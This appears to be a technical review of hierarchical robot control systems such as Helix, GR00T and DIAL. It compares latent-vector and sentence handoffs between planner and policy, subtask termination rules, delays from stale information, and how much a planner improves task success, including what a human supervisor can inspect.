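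In Helix, the policy receives a latent vector instead of the words of the command. When someone told a robot to "Pick up the desert item", it picked up a toy cactus, so the vector must have carried enough information to identify the cactus. Hi Robot's planner would have turned that request into something like "pick up the toy cactus", and a supervisor could have objected before the arm moved. With Helix, the supervisor has no such instruction to read between the request and the arm's movement.

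Even if a perfect translator turned each latent vector into a five-word sentence, seven to nine sentences would arrive every second, nearly ten times as fast as most people read, although software could hide the repeats. The policy does output a readable estimate of what percentage of the task is complete, which helps the robot move from one behaviour to the next.

Helix's policy gets information about the request only through the latent vector. In that respect, Helix suits a checkpoint better than RT-H or VP-VLA, but nobody knows how to check the vector.

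Figure extended the design to the whole body in January 2026. The planner described in *Introducing Helix 02* still sends vectors to the policy, which now sets targets for every joint 200 times a second. A third network, System 0, carries out those targets 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. It has ten million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The policy's targets are joint positions, so software can compare them with known limits, but the planner's vector has no units and no obvious limits.

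In the main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and no human help. If the planner runs as often as it did in the first Helix, it sends between 1,700 and 2,200 vectors in that time.

Helix 2.5 followed in September 2026. Figure tested it on tidying toys, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that had supplied no training data, according to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a write-up from a Korean software community. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts with pretraining on recordings of human behaviour, and 35 without it.

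According to the write-up, Figure made a separate policy for each chore, so a supervisor who knows which policy is loaded also knows roughly what the robot will attempt. Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model, and researchers can study such a model's internal numbers by watching how they behave when it describes pictures in words. Helix 2.5 started from random weights and was trained on human movements, so researchers can't use this method on it, and any vectors inside it are probably harder to decode.

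### GR00T

*GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's open model for humanoids, hands over many vectors instead of one. Its vision-language module produces a vector for every piece of the image and of the instruction, and the action network can draw on any of them. The action network is a *diffusion transformer*, which starts from random numbers and refines them over a few steps into an action chunk. The vision-language module runs about 10 times a second on a data-centre chip, and motor commands come out at 120 a second, or about 12 for each pass. The vectors come from the language model's twelfth layer, partway through, so the model never chooses a word. NVIDIA uses this layer because it found that doing so made the robot both faster and more successful.

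The slower part of the two-part design may not do much planning, although NVIDIA presents the design as inspired by human cognition. In *DIAL*, Chen and colleagues object that many systems of this type use the vision-language model mainly to encode the camera images and the instruction. It is doubtful that such a module counts as a planner, as with AR-VLA's slower thread. A supervisor who could decode every vector might find a good description of the kitchen and the request but no decision to approve.

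GR00T N1 also loses much of the training advantage because NVIDIA kept its language part frozen. Training on movement errors can damage a language model's existing knowledge. Later versions were somewhat less restrictive. Chen and colleagues report that GR00T N1.6 has a larger action network and that training also adjusts the last layers of its vision-language model.

Progress on unfamiliar objects has been modest. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* reports 15% success with a new object and no extra training, where N1 had scored zero. Success rose to 55% after further training on videos of people handling the object. That training used FLARE, which trains the network's internal features to match those of future camera images. For GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA still refers readers to the N1 paper for the architecture, and the action network again works from vision, language and the state of the robot's body.

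### What the research designs compare

In HiRT (2024), Zhang, Guo and colleagues had a large vision-language model update a stored vector at a low rate while a small vision policy used the vector to move an arm. On static tasks, the robot succeeded about as often as with earlier models and received commands twice as often. On dynamic tasks in the real world, success rose from 48% to 75%. This gain probably comes from the speed of the small policy, so a planner that sent sentences to an equally fast policy might have gained as much.

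Fast-in-Slow (2025), by Hao Chen, Jiaming Liu and colleagues, uses the last layers of the language model as the fast policy instead of adding a separate one. The whole network runs occasionally, and the last layers run more often, using fresh sensor readings and the stored output of the earlier layers. The team reports average success rates 8% above the best earlier systems in simulation and 11% above them on real robots, at 117.7 commands a second. With eight commands in a chunk, that is about 15 runs of the fast layers a second. The handoff occurs between two layers of one network, so recording what is passed requires access to the network's internals.

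DIAL differs from both because its designers decided in advance what the vectors should contain. The planner, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, predicts what its own image encoder would produce from the camera view a short time ahead, usually 16 motor commands later. The prediction consists of 64 vectors, each covering one patch of the image. The policy receives these vectors, the encoder's output for the current view, and the positions of the robot's joints, but not the instruction. It then works out a movement that leads from the current view to the predicted one. In the mug task, the prediction might encode a view with the gripper closer to the handle.

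Training penalises the squared distance between the prediction x and the encoder's output for the view that actually followed:

prediction error = ‖x − Enc(view 16 commands later)‖²

In the first half of training, the planner learns only to predict, while the policy trains with the true future views. In the second half, the policy uses the planner's predictions, and its movement errors also adjust the planner. When the first half was skipped, average success on a real humanoid fell from 77.5% to 57.5% on familiar tasks and from 58.3% to 30.0% in unfamiliar conditions.

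Chen and colleagues tested DIAL on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Given 1,000 demonstrations per task, it succeeded 70.2% of the time, against 55.0% for FLARE and 47.6% for GR00T N1.6. They then cut the demonstrations to 100 per task and compared several ways of connecting the two halves:

| Connection between planner and policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Features from a frozen vision-language model | 21.8% |
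| The same, with the language model trained on robot actions | 30.6% |
| Prediction used only as a training exercise | 51.9% |
| Prediction added to the other features | 49.6% |
| The same, with a separate camera input for the policy | 47.2% |
| DIAL, with the prediction as the policy's target | 58.3% |
| DIAL, with the prediction in another network's features | 47.2% |

In this experiment, using movement errors to train the language model added about 9 points. Also training it to predict the future added around 20 more.

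Chen and colleagues think the policy in the weaker designs ignores the prediction and takes shortcuts from the camera image. The scores fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the comparisons don't directly test whether the arm follows when the prediction is changed. The drop from 49.6% to 47.2% could also be chance, even with 1,200 attempts per design. Policies can bypass readable messages as well as vectors.

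None of DIAL's baselines uses a text handoff, and the main results for HiRT and Fast-in-Slow don't isolate the effect of one. The capacity argument for vectors is plausible, but these experiments don't show that a vector works better than a good sentence when everything else is equal. They suggest that performance and interpretability don't have to conflict, because the most successful design in the table was also the one whose vectors had a specified meaning.

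### What a supervisor loses

| What a supervisor might do | With a sentence | With a latent vector |
|---|---|---|
| Record the message | Yes | Yes |
| Understand it on arrival | Yes, if messages come slowly enough | No |
| Work out later what it contained | Yes | Partly, with a decoder |
| Block it because of its content | A person can | Only software can, with some error rate |
| Correct it | Edit the words | Change the request to the planner |

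Latent vectors are easy to record because a vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers, sent eight times a second, takes up only about 58 megabytes an hour, which is little compared with the camera video. An investigator would also want the request, the images, the motor commands and a timestamp for each, since a vector is hard to interpret without the networks and the scene that go with it.

After an accident, investigators could replay the recorded vectors through the same policy in simulation. They could also train a *probe*, a small network that learns from labelled examples to predict some fact from a vector, such as which object the robot is reaching for, or use a decoder that produces words, like DualCoT-VLA's. All of these methods have limits. A probe, for example, can detect only what its builders chose to train it on, and even if it detects information about a hand in the vector, the policy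 may not have used that information.

DIAL's vectors are easier to examine because they have a specified meaning. Chen and colleagues reduced each patch's vector to three numbers, displayed them as colours, and compared the predicted view with the view that followed. In the examples they show, including one of a robot picking up a phone, the two look similar around the object and its destination. They also made a heat map of the patches where the prediction differs most from the present view. The pictures cover only a handful of examples, with no measured error rate. They are still a promising start, because a robot could display the heat map while working, using only the prediction and the current image.

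For the mug, the space above the top shelf would presumably light up. The supervisor would see where the planner predicts a change, but not what kind of change, or whether the prediction accounts for the hand. Software could also compare each prediction with the view 16 commands later and raise an alarm if they differ, but by then the arm would have moved. The second half of DIAL's training adjusts the vectors to suit the policy, so they may no longer encode only a prediction, although training still penalizes wrong predictions.

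A supervisor can still stop a robot whose planner passes latent vectors to the policy, or refuse the original request, but can't read the planner's choice and reject it before the policy acts on it. A classifier that scans every vector and blocks suspicious ones would be fast enough, but the supervisor would then depend on another network whose failure rate someone has to measure.

### The designers' reply

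Designers can answer that a readable message was never as informative as it looked. In Figure's demonstration of Helix 02, a robot with its hands full nudged a drawer shut with its hip and raised the dishwasher door with its foot. A supervisor who had approved "close the drawer" would not have known that the robot would use its hip. The sentence in the mug task likewise does not mention the hand.

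This is a fair point, but the vector may still leave out the hand. Training on demonstrations rewards the planner for passing on whatever helps the policy reproduce them. If no recording showed a hand on the shelf, training didn't reward the planner for passing that information on, though some of it may get through anyway if the vector comes from a model trained on many pictures of people. If the handoff is a sentence, the supervisor can at least see that it doesn't mention the hand and ask about it.

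A system can combine the two kinds of handoff. In DualVLN (2025), a navigation system by Wei, Wan and colleagues, the planner marks a point in the camera image for the robot to head towards and also passes on latent features. The fast policy, a small diffusion transformer, uses both to produce a smooth path and steer around moving obstacles. The team trained the two parts separately to preserve the planner's general abilities, so it gave up some of the feedback from movement to planning. DualVLN still did better than earlier methods on the navigation benchmarks the team used.

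A person can check the marked point at a glance and stop the robot if the point lies on a staircase, without decoding the latent features. Dragging the point to the corridor may not correct the route, because the latent features stay the same and may still direct the robot to the stairs. Researchers can test this by moving the point, keeping the features fixed, and seeing which of the two the robot follows.

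## When control returns to the planner, and what it misses meanwhile

After the planner sends a message, neither it nor anyone who checks only its messages can influence the motors until a termination condition ends the subtask. Suppose the top shelf is empty when the planner sends "place the mug on the top shelf", and a second later somebody rests a hand there. The delay before the planner can change the message depends on the rule that ends the subtask and on the planner's response time after that.

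### Timers and predicted durations

The simplest rule is to return control to the planner after a fixed interval, such as the one second used in Hi Robot. Misreading the scene can't affect the timing, but neither can a real change in the scene. With an eight-second timer, a robot that puts the mug down after three seconds remains under a completed command for another five, and if a hand reaches onto the shelf just after the start, nearly eight seconds may pass before the planner checks the scene again. Hu and colleagues found that long intervals made multi-step tasks run out of time, while very short ones required many more planner calls. They recommend four to eight seconds, but their scenes were static, so the advice may not suit a shelf that people reach into.

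The planner can instead predict how long each command will take. This rule performed worst of the three that Hu and colleagues compared, probably because the policy's movements vary from one attempt to the next. If the planner allows four seconds and the gripper needs a second try, the time may run out while it is still holding the mug in the air.

### Success detectors

A success detector, usually a vision-language model, estimates from recent camera images whether the robot has carried out the command. Hu and colleagues got their best results on long tasks with one, but it can report success too early or not at all.

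A simulation experiment tested how much these errors matter by corrupting a detector's answers at random. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false reports of success did far more damage than missed successes, probably because the planner moved on to the next command before the current one was finished. In the mug task, it might send the robot for a second mug while the first was still in the gripper.

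Missed successes were easy to recover from in the test because each answer had an independent chance of error, so a later check would usually correct an earlier one. But if the edge of the shelf hides the mug from the camera, a real detector will probably give the same wrong answer every time, and the subtask may never end.

Frequent checks also make a premature report of success more likely. If errors are independent, a detector with a 10% chance of a false success at each check has a 57% chance of at least one in eight checks (1 − 0.9⁸). Requiring two positives in a row would cut the chance of a false report to about 6%. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) describes a Minecraft-playing agent that uses this rule. Two positives stop the subtask, and a separate step then verifies the result. A step limit ends the subtask if the detector never fires.

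Real detectors make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, which was the more harmful error in Hu and colleagues' experiment. More reasoning didn't correct this, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the image to the part that decides the outcome raised the best score by about two points.

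The top scorer was Gemini 3 Flash, and stronger general models now exist, so 0.77 may already be out of date. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, reports that a specially trained judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by a familiar model of robot, but on unfamiliar laboratories and robots it was no better at telling successes from failures than the general model it came from.

Some of the difficulty is that a camera image often can't show whether a gripper is touching a mug or has stopped a millimetre short. In Hu and colleagues' simulated tests, the simulator supplied the detector with data on which objects were touching.

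Joint readings can also mislead a robot. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a real gripper close too early, so that the readings matched a successful grasp while the camera showed that the gripper was empty. In 46 of 50 trials, the fast policy, a VLA called π0, carried on to the destination without the cup, a failure that Li and colleagues call *false completion*. Removing the joint readings from its input reduced this to 17 trials, but also lowered its success rate in ordinary trials from 70% to 40%. Such failures are a reason not to end a subtask merely because the policy has finished its usual motion.

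### Events and interruptions

Control can also return when a particular event occurs, such as the gripper opening or closing in VP-VLA. Such a rule misses any other event. If the mug slips out while the gripper stays closed, the rule isn't triggered. A rule that responds to any large change in the image would probably catch the fall, but it would also respond to someone walking past.

After the robot drops an object, the planner needs a way to avoid trying the same recovery forever. In *EMERGE-Policy* (2026), each subgoal specifies an object, the intended change and a criterion for completion. If the result doesn't meet the criterion, the robot attempts a recovery. After a preset number of failures, such as two, the planner revises the whole plan.

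A planner that watches live video can look for problems without a separate detector. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Stopping is the right response to a hand on the shelf, if it happens in time. For other kinds of event, the model's timing was off by about a second on average, and a hand moving at half a metre a second would cover nearly half a metre in that time.

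A person can also interrupt, and may notice problems that no one built a detector for. But they have to see the problem, say something, and wait for the speech software and the planner to respond. If that takes three seconds, an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 30 centimetres before it begins to brake.

### Staleness

Under all of these rules, the planner needs time to answer. The robot either stops while it waits (*synchronous* operation) or keeps moving under the old message (*asynchronous* operation). Asynchronous operation avoids the pauses, and a robot that has to balance needs it, but the planner's answer is based on a scene that may have changed by the time it arrives.

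*Staleness* is the age of the information behind a message at the moment the fast policy acts on it:

staleness = time of the action − time the planner's camera image was taken

The clock starts when the camera takes the image, so staleness includes the planner's computation and any network delay. Suppose someone slides a tray along a counter at 0.3 metres a second, and the planner takes two seconds to answer. By the time the policy receives the plan, the tray has moved

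0.3 m/s × 2 s = 0.6 m.

The policy then keeps using that plan until the next one arrives. If the planner immediately takes a new image and spends another two seconds on it, the image behind the first plan is four seconds old when the second plan arrives, and the tray is 1.2 metres from where that image showed it.

Like Helix and AR-VLA, the system described in *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (Zou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has a fast half that was trained with delayed information. The slow half updates one to three times a second and the fast half 25 to 30 times. During training, the fast half receives images taken a random time after the slow half's image, up to roughly two slow updates later.

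The effect of an outdated image depends on the format of the planner's message. "Pick up the tray" contains no position, so a VLA can look for the tray in its current image. That instruction goes out of date only when the decision behind it does, for example when a hand appears on the shelf. A crosshair placed on a two-second-old image, however, may point at an empty counter. A supervisor who approves a message is approving it for the scene in the planner's image, and the time spent reading it adds to the delay.

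### Action chunks and real-time chunking

The fast policy also has a delay, though a much shorter one. Action chunks help because the robot has commands left to run while the network computes more. A simple synchronous policy runs part of a chunk, stops, and computes the next. Computing the next chunk during the motion removes the pause but can make the robot jerk where the chunks meet. For example, the old chunk might take the gripper over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching halfway requires a sudden change of direction, and averaging the two may send the gripper straight at the obstacle.

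Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solved this with *real-time chunking*. In their illustration, each chunk has 16 commands, and the robot carries out four of them in the time it takes to compute a new chunk:

1. The network starts a new chunk from the latest image while the robot continues with the old one.
2. Software estimates how many commands will run before the new chunk is ready, using the longest recent delay. Here the answer is four.
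3. It fixes the first four commands of the new chunk at their old values, because the robot will already have carried them out.
4. It pulls the next seven towards their old values, strongly at first and then less and less, so the new image can still change them.
5. The network generates the last five freely, since the old chunk doesn't extend that far.
6. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

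The method needs no retraining and suits policies that build up a chunk over several steps, as GR00T's does. At each of these steps, it nudges the unfinished chunk towards the fixed commands, much as photo software fills a hole in a picture to match its surroundings.

Black and colleagues compared real-time chunking with other methods on six real two-arm tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, over 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time. When they added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, real-time chunking completed the tasks as quickly as before, while the stop-and-compute method slowed steadily. Averaging made the robot shake so badly that its protective stop was triggered. Real-time chunking also coped best with delay in 12 simulated tasks involving motions such as throwing, catching and balancing.

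The robot can't use new information to change the fixed commands. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, these commands covered about 0.32 seconds, during which the tray would move ten centimetres. The method also requires the delay to be at most half the length of a chunk. Chunks in the real tests lasted one second, so the limit was half a second, which is far too short for a planner that takes two seconds.

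### Training the policy to use old information

In *Leap-VLA*, a November 2026 paper from the carmaker Leapmotor, Yang, Shen and colleagues accept that some information will be old and train the policy to cope with it. The slow half of their system, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, encodes the instruction and a camera image and stores the result. The fast half combines this stored context with new images, the current joint positions and the age of the context.

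In training, the team pairs each moment of a recording with context from up to two seconds earlier and gives the policy the age of that context. They also blank out part of the old image, and more of it the older it is, because a policy trained on intact old images tended to blend old and new information when the two disagreed.

They tested each ingredient on simulated tabletop tasks, with 500 attempts per figure. A policy with ordinary training succeeded 97.5% of the time when the slow half refreshed the context every 0.2 seconds. The results with slower refreshes were:

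| Training | Refresh every 1 s | Refresh every 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 61.4% |
| With old context | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| And the age of the context | 94.5% | 92.9% |
| And partly blanked old images | 95.9% | 95.5% |

Most of the recovery came from training the policy with old context. Giving the policy the context's age added only one or two points, which could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

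Yang and colleagues ran seven tasks 50 times each on real robots. Refreshing the context at every fourth control step gave an average success rate of 90%, compared with 92% for refreshing it at every step. The slower refresh made no difference on four tasks and lowered the success rate by four to six points on the other three.

The slow half needed only about 47 milliseconds per refresh, and the team chose the two-second interval, so these results don't show that a robot can work with a planner that takes two seconds to answer. The context was at most 1.5 seconds old when the policy used it. Such a planner would supply information two to four seconds old, beyond the range used in training. The scenes were also nearly static, so the tests included nothing like the moving tray. The design allows an extra refresh when the image changes sharply or the gripper opens or closes, but the reported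 tests didn't use it.

The team also reduced the computation needed for real-time chunking by leaving out its most demanding calculation. With no correction, the first movement of a new chunk was 1.9 times as large as a typical movement within a chunk. Real-time chunking reduced the ratio to 1.2, and the version without that calculation reduced it to 1.04.

### When to think longer

A planner can often choose better with more time, but the scene may change in the meantime. *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses extra computation only when its confidence is low. The planner first writes a short record of progress and proposes the next subtask. Software then calculates the average probability the network gave to the words it chose and, for the progress record, how far each word scored ahead of the next-best option. If either figure is below a threshold set for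 the task, a search begins.

In the search, the planner proposes several subtasks, and an image model predicts what the robot's head camera would show after each one. Another model scores the predictions. The search adds further steps to the best candidates, and a final model uses the surviving sequences to write the next subtask.

In one test, the planner had to choose which two books to swap so that four books would end up in order of height. On starting arrangements absent from the training data, search raised the share of correct choices from 50% to 74%. On real robots, with ten trials per task, it raised the number of successes from six to nine for the books, and from five to seven for both making milk tea and tidying a room. Ten trials is a small sample, but success rose on all three tasks. Extra computation helped a lot at first, then progressively less.

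The books stay where they are while the planner searches, so this test says little about the cost of delay. That cost is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose search raises the chance of a correct choice from 50% to 74% but takes an extra five seconds (an invented figure), and that changes which make the choice useless occur at random, r times a second on average. Search is worthwhile only if

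0.74 × e^(−5r) > 0.50,

which requires r to be below about 0.078, or fewer than one such change every 13 seconds. A shelf of books meets that condition easily. A kitchen counter with someone working at it might not.

The rule in τ0-VLA depends on the planner's uncertainty but not on how quickly the scene is changing. A person reaching into view might well raise that uncertainty and so trigger a long search just when a quick answer matters most.

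### When no message arrives

The robot in τ0-VLA doesn't wait for the search to finish. The planner stores its current subtask about once a second, and the policy reads the stored copy about 30 times a second. If the planner is slow or fails, the policy continues with the last subtask. The fast half of Zou and colleagues' system likewise keeps using the last stored context. This works well for a short delay, but the policy can't distinguish a slow planner from a crashed one, so it could continue indefinitely.

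If the planner fails, the policy can reasonably finish its current subtask when that subtask is short and has a clear end. For example, a robot holding a mug just above an empty shelf should probably put it down. Other subtasks have no visible end, such as adding salt, which hardly changes what the camera shows. In Cai and colleagues' cooking test, policies working without a planner tended for this reason to add salt repeatedly or skip it. If the planner failed just after sending "add salt", the policy might keep salting the eggs.

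Holding still suits an arm in free space, but it is a bad choice if the gripper is pressing on someone's hand, since it may keep up the pressure. A walking robot can't simply hold still. In Black and colleagues' simulated tasks, the commands were forces, so there was no position to hold.

A trained policy may not hold still even when that is the right choice. Yang and colleagues point out that VLAs usually learn only from successful demonstrations, so their training contains no examples in which the right response is to do nothing. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, their policy grasped other things or knocked them over. After they added 240 training episodes in which the correct action was to stay still, the policy still moved in about 40% of video frames. Further training, which included written descriptions of the scene, reduced this to zero, and the robot still completed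 all 20 feasible trials. An early version of a separate check had learned to recognise the scene instead of the mismatch between instruction and scene, so it blocked the feasible tasks too. Ordinary software that halts the arm when messages stop arriving would be easier to trust.

Retreating is useful when the robot is in someone's way. Zou and colleagues expected their popcorn-serving robot to return to its home position and wait if its cup had fallen over, was upside down or had disappeared, and it did so in 23 of 24 trials. But the robot has to move to retreat, and the planner isn't there to check whether the path is clear. A robot holding a full cup over a counter may do better to put the cup down before retreating.

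The planner can't choose a fallback after it has failed, so it should include one in each message, with an expiry time, as in "place the mug on the top shelf; if there is no update within two seconds, stop and hold". A supervisor could read and correct this instruction before the robot moves, and simple software on the robot could enforce it. The expiry time has to be longer than the planner's normal interval between messages, or the robot will keep stopping while the planner is working normally. An expiry time this long can protect against a crashed planner, but not against outdated information about a moving hand. If a hand moves at 0.3 metres a second and the robot can tolerate an error of 15 centimetres, information about the hand's position is too old after half a second.

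## Comparing the pair with a policy alone and a language model alone

Passing control between a planner and a policy takes time and adds ways to fail, so robot makers need a good reason to use both instead of either one alone. The usual reason is that small chances of failure at each step add up over a long task.

### How failures multiply

Suppose that clearing a table takes ten steps and the fast policy gets each one right 95% of the time. If failures are independent and a single one ruins the task, the robot clears the table with probability

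0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A policy that looks dependable in a video of any one step would therefore fail at four tables in ten.

A planner can improve on this by checking each step and ordering a second attempt. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the planner detects a failure. With at most one retry, the chance that a step ends well is

s = p + (1 − p) × d × p.

With p = 0.95 and perfect detection, s is 0.9975, and all ten steps succeed 98% of the time. The robot repeats only one step for every two tables, so the retries add little time.

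Real detectors are worse, and the best one in the FailBench tests had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. If a detector catches 77% of failures and accepts every good step, the total success rate is 87%. If it also rejects 23% of good steps, and the robot redoes each one with the usual 5% risk of failure, the total success rate falls to 78% and the robot repeats about five times as many steps.

| Ten steps at 95% each | Chance that all succeed |
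|---|---|
| No retries | 60% |
| One retry, perfect detection | 98% |
| One retry, 77% of failures detected | 87% |
| The same, with 23% of good steps rejected | 78% |
| One retry, perfect detection, half of failures beyond repair | 77% |

The last row allows for failures that no retry can fix, such as a broken glass. Retries also help less when both attempts fail for the same reason, for instance because the gripper is too small for the bowl. The first row probably understates how well a policy does alone. A VLA constantly receives new images, so if it misses the bowl, it may reach again without an instruction from a planner.

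### The pair against the policy alone

Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much difference a planner makes, using a simulated two-armed robot at a table and 15 tasks. Five tasks were short, such as putting a banana in a bowl, five were longer, such as moving three cubes into a cup, and five needed some reasoning, such as putting the sourest fruit in a bowl. Each system had 200 trials per task and two minutes per trial.

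All three systems used the same VLA. The first used the VLA alone, with the task as its instruction. The second added a simple planner that received the raw camera image, answered without written reasoning, kept no record of earlier steps and took over again after a fixed time. The third combined the best options from the team's earlier tests: a planner that reasons before it answers, a success detector, a text description of the scene, and a summary of lessons from ten previous attempts at the same task.

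| | Policy alone | Simple pair | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Long tasks | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
| Reasoning tasks | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Real robot, fruits placed correctly | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The standard errors in simulation are between 0.9 and 1.4 points, so the differences on long and reasoning tasks are far too big to be due to chance. The simple planner made no difference on short tasks, where there was nothing to break into smaller steps.

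Long tasks have more steps that can fail, but this explains only part of the gap on them. Four of the long tasks require moving two objects, and one requires moving three. If each movement succeeded as often as a short task, the policy alone would finish about 46% of the long tasks, but it finished 25%. It must also have had trouble with the longer instructions, which fits the team's point that VLAs learn mainly from short recordings. By the same calculation, the simple pair finished 41%, close to the predicted 45%, and the best pair finished 67%, above the predicted 59%. These predictions are rough, because some objects in the long tasks may be easier to grip than those in the short ones.

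On the real robot, the task was to put fruits on plates of the matching colour, in five trials with three fruits each. With so few trials, the lead of 12 fruits over nine could easily be luck, but the lead of 12 over three is much harder to explain that way. In one run, the robot put a fruit in the wrong place, and the planner had it correct the mistake.

### Which parts of the pair mattered

Hu and colleagues also changed one part at a time while keeping the rest of a standard system fixed. These are the results on long tasks:

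| Part | Option | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without and with written reasoning | 48.7%, 58.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without and with written reasoning | 47.0%, 52.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with written reasoning | 53.1% |
| Fast policy | Three billion parameters | 52.4% |
| | One billion parameters | 41.3% |
| | One billion, with further training in the test simulator | 7.5% |
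| Return to planner | Success detector | 57.4% |
| | Eight-second timer | 52.4% |
| | Duration predicted by the planner | 43.5% |
| Scene information | Image only | 38.8% |
| | Image, description and boxes around objects | 47.9% |
| | Image, description and which objects are touching | 52.4% |

Written reasoning helped, but the size of the planner hardly mattered. The smallest model, with reasoning switched on, did at least as well as the largest. Hu and colleagues suggest that tabletop tasks need little knowledge beyond what a small model has, and that a large one might be worth using for something like an unfamiliar coffee machine. If the result holds more widely, using a small planner would also reduce staleness, because it can usually answer sooner.

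The choice of fast policy made far more difference. When the team gave the smaller VLA extra training on demonstrations from the same simulator as the tests, success dropped from 41.3% to 7.5% on long tasks and from 63.4% to 54.6% on short ones. The probable cause is that such training makes a VLA less responsive to changes in wording, while a planner rarely phrases a command exactly as the training data did. A company that tunes a policy for one customer's kitchen could therefore make the pair perform worse without noticing, if it tests the policy only on the instructions used for tuning.

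The planner also did better when it learned what the policy could do. Lessons from ten earlier attempts raised success on long tasks from 52.4% to 60.0%, while keeping a longer record of the current attempt made little difference. These lessons were two or three short points about which commands worked. They roughly describe what the VLA can carry out, which an engineer would otherwise have to specify in the options framework.

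Hu and colleagues tested whether a better fast policy would make the planner unnecessary. They wrote a controller that used data from the simulator to carry out short commands almost perfectly, but did nothing if it couldn't parse a command. With the full planner, it finished about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. Removing parts of the planning system could reduce that figure almost to zero. A policy that is excellent at short tasks still needs a planner, although, as the team acknowledges, one that could carry out any task directly would not.

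The main findings also held with different models. On a set of simulated tasks that combined reasoning with two movements, a VLA from Physical Intelligence succeeded 43.3% of the time without a planner, 70.0% with a Qwen planner in the simple arrangement and 83.8% with one in the best arrangement. Making the planner eight times as large did not improve the results. When the team trained the VLA further on a single instruction, the pair's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%.

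The best simulated pair used the simulator's contact data, which a real robot wouldn't have, in both its scene description and its success detector. In the standard system, replacing this data with boxes drawn from the camera image lowered performance on long tasks by 4.5 points, and a detector without it would presumably make more mistakes too. On the real robot, which had only its cameras, the pair still did much better than the policy alone, so the benefit of a planner doesn't depend on the simulator's data, though the 67% figure may well depend on it.

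The scenes were also static, and the study treated the planner's delay as unimportant. An eight-second timer allows about 15 planner calls in a two-minute trial. If each call took five seconds and the robot waited for the answers, the planner would add 75 seconds. That delay might be acceptable for sorting fruit, but the study can't show how well the pair would work if someone else were moving the fruit.

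### The pair against a language model alone

Hu and colleagues had no system in which the language model moved the robot by itself. Berman and colleagues compared several degrees of control and found that a model's success depended as much on the robot's body and the control method as on the model. A model that looked incompetent with one set of controls could look useful with another.

| What the language model controlled | Best result |
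|---|---|
| A humanoid's joints | Never stood up from the floor |
| A robot arm's gripper, movement by movement | 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| A trained walking policy on a four-legged robot | 54 out of 100 on navigation tasks |
| A VLA on the robot arm | Far more kitchen tasks than by direct control, but fewer than the VLA alone |

For the kitchen tasks, the team ran 200 trials per model with a simulated arm on a fixed base, using 40 tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark. Under direct control, the model received camera images and force readings after each movement, then chose how to move and turn the gripper next. Newer models reached, touched and gripped the right object much more often than older ones, but few attempts succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had the highest success rate, at 5.5%.

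Much of the difficulty was in judging where the gripper was. The team gave the models a cursor to move around the gripper camera's image and find out what was at a point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects, which contain similar information, made little difference.

In the paired setup, MolmoAct, a VLA that had learned these kinds of task, proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. Every language model did much better this way than by direct control, but substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse in this setup than two of its predecessors because it overrode good movements too often.

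The language model was more useful when MolmoAct needed help. The team created three tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone and ran each model 36 times. Several models completed some of them, but only Mythos Preview solved a sizeable share. Older models mostly accepted good and bad proposals from MolmoAct at the same rate. Newer ones deferred less on the unfamiliar tasks, so they could detect a problem even when they couldn't fix it.

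These results seem to contradict those of Hu and colleagues, who found that a planner usually helped and never did harm. The difference probably comes from what the language model was allowed to change. Hu and colleagues' planner chose a command every few seconds and left the movements to the VLA, whereas Berman and colleagues' models ruled on every movement, which gave them hundreds of chances to spoil a good attempt. MolmoAct was also already competent at the 40 familiar tasks, so a supervisor could add little, much as the simple planner added nothing on short tasks.

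Written reasoning helped all of Hu and colleagues' planners, but it made little difference to most of the models that Berman and colleagues tested, and sometimes hurt performance. Berman and colleagues suspect that long reasoning interferes with quick reactions. Reasoning is plausibly more useful for deciding what to do next than for adjusting a gripper by a centimetre.

The language model steered the four-legged robot by camera, sending speed and direction commands to a trained walking policy. The 11 navigation tasks included mazes, searches and returning to the start from memory. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100. The models had the most trouble keeping track of where the robot was, and giving them a compass heading helped more than most of the extra images the team tried.

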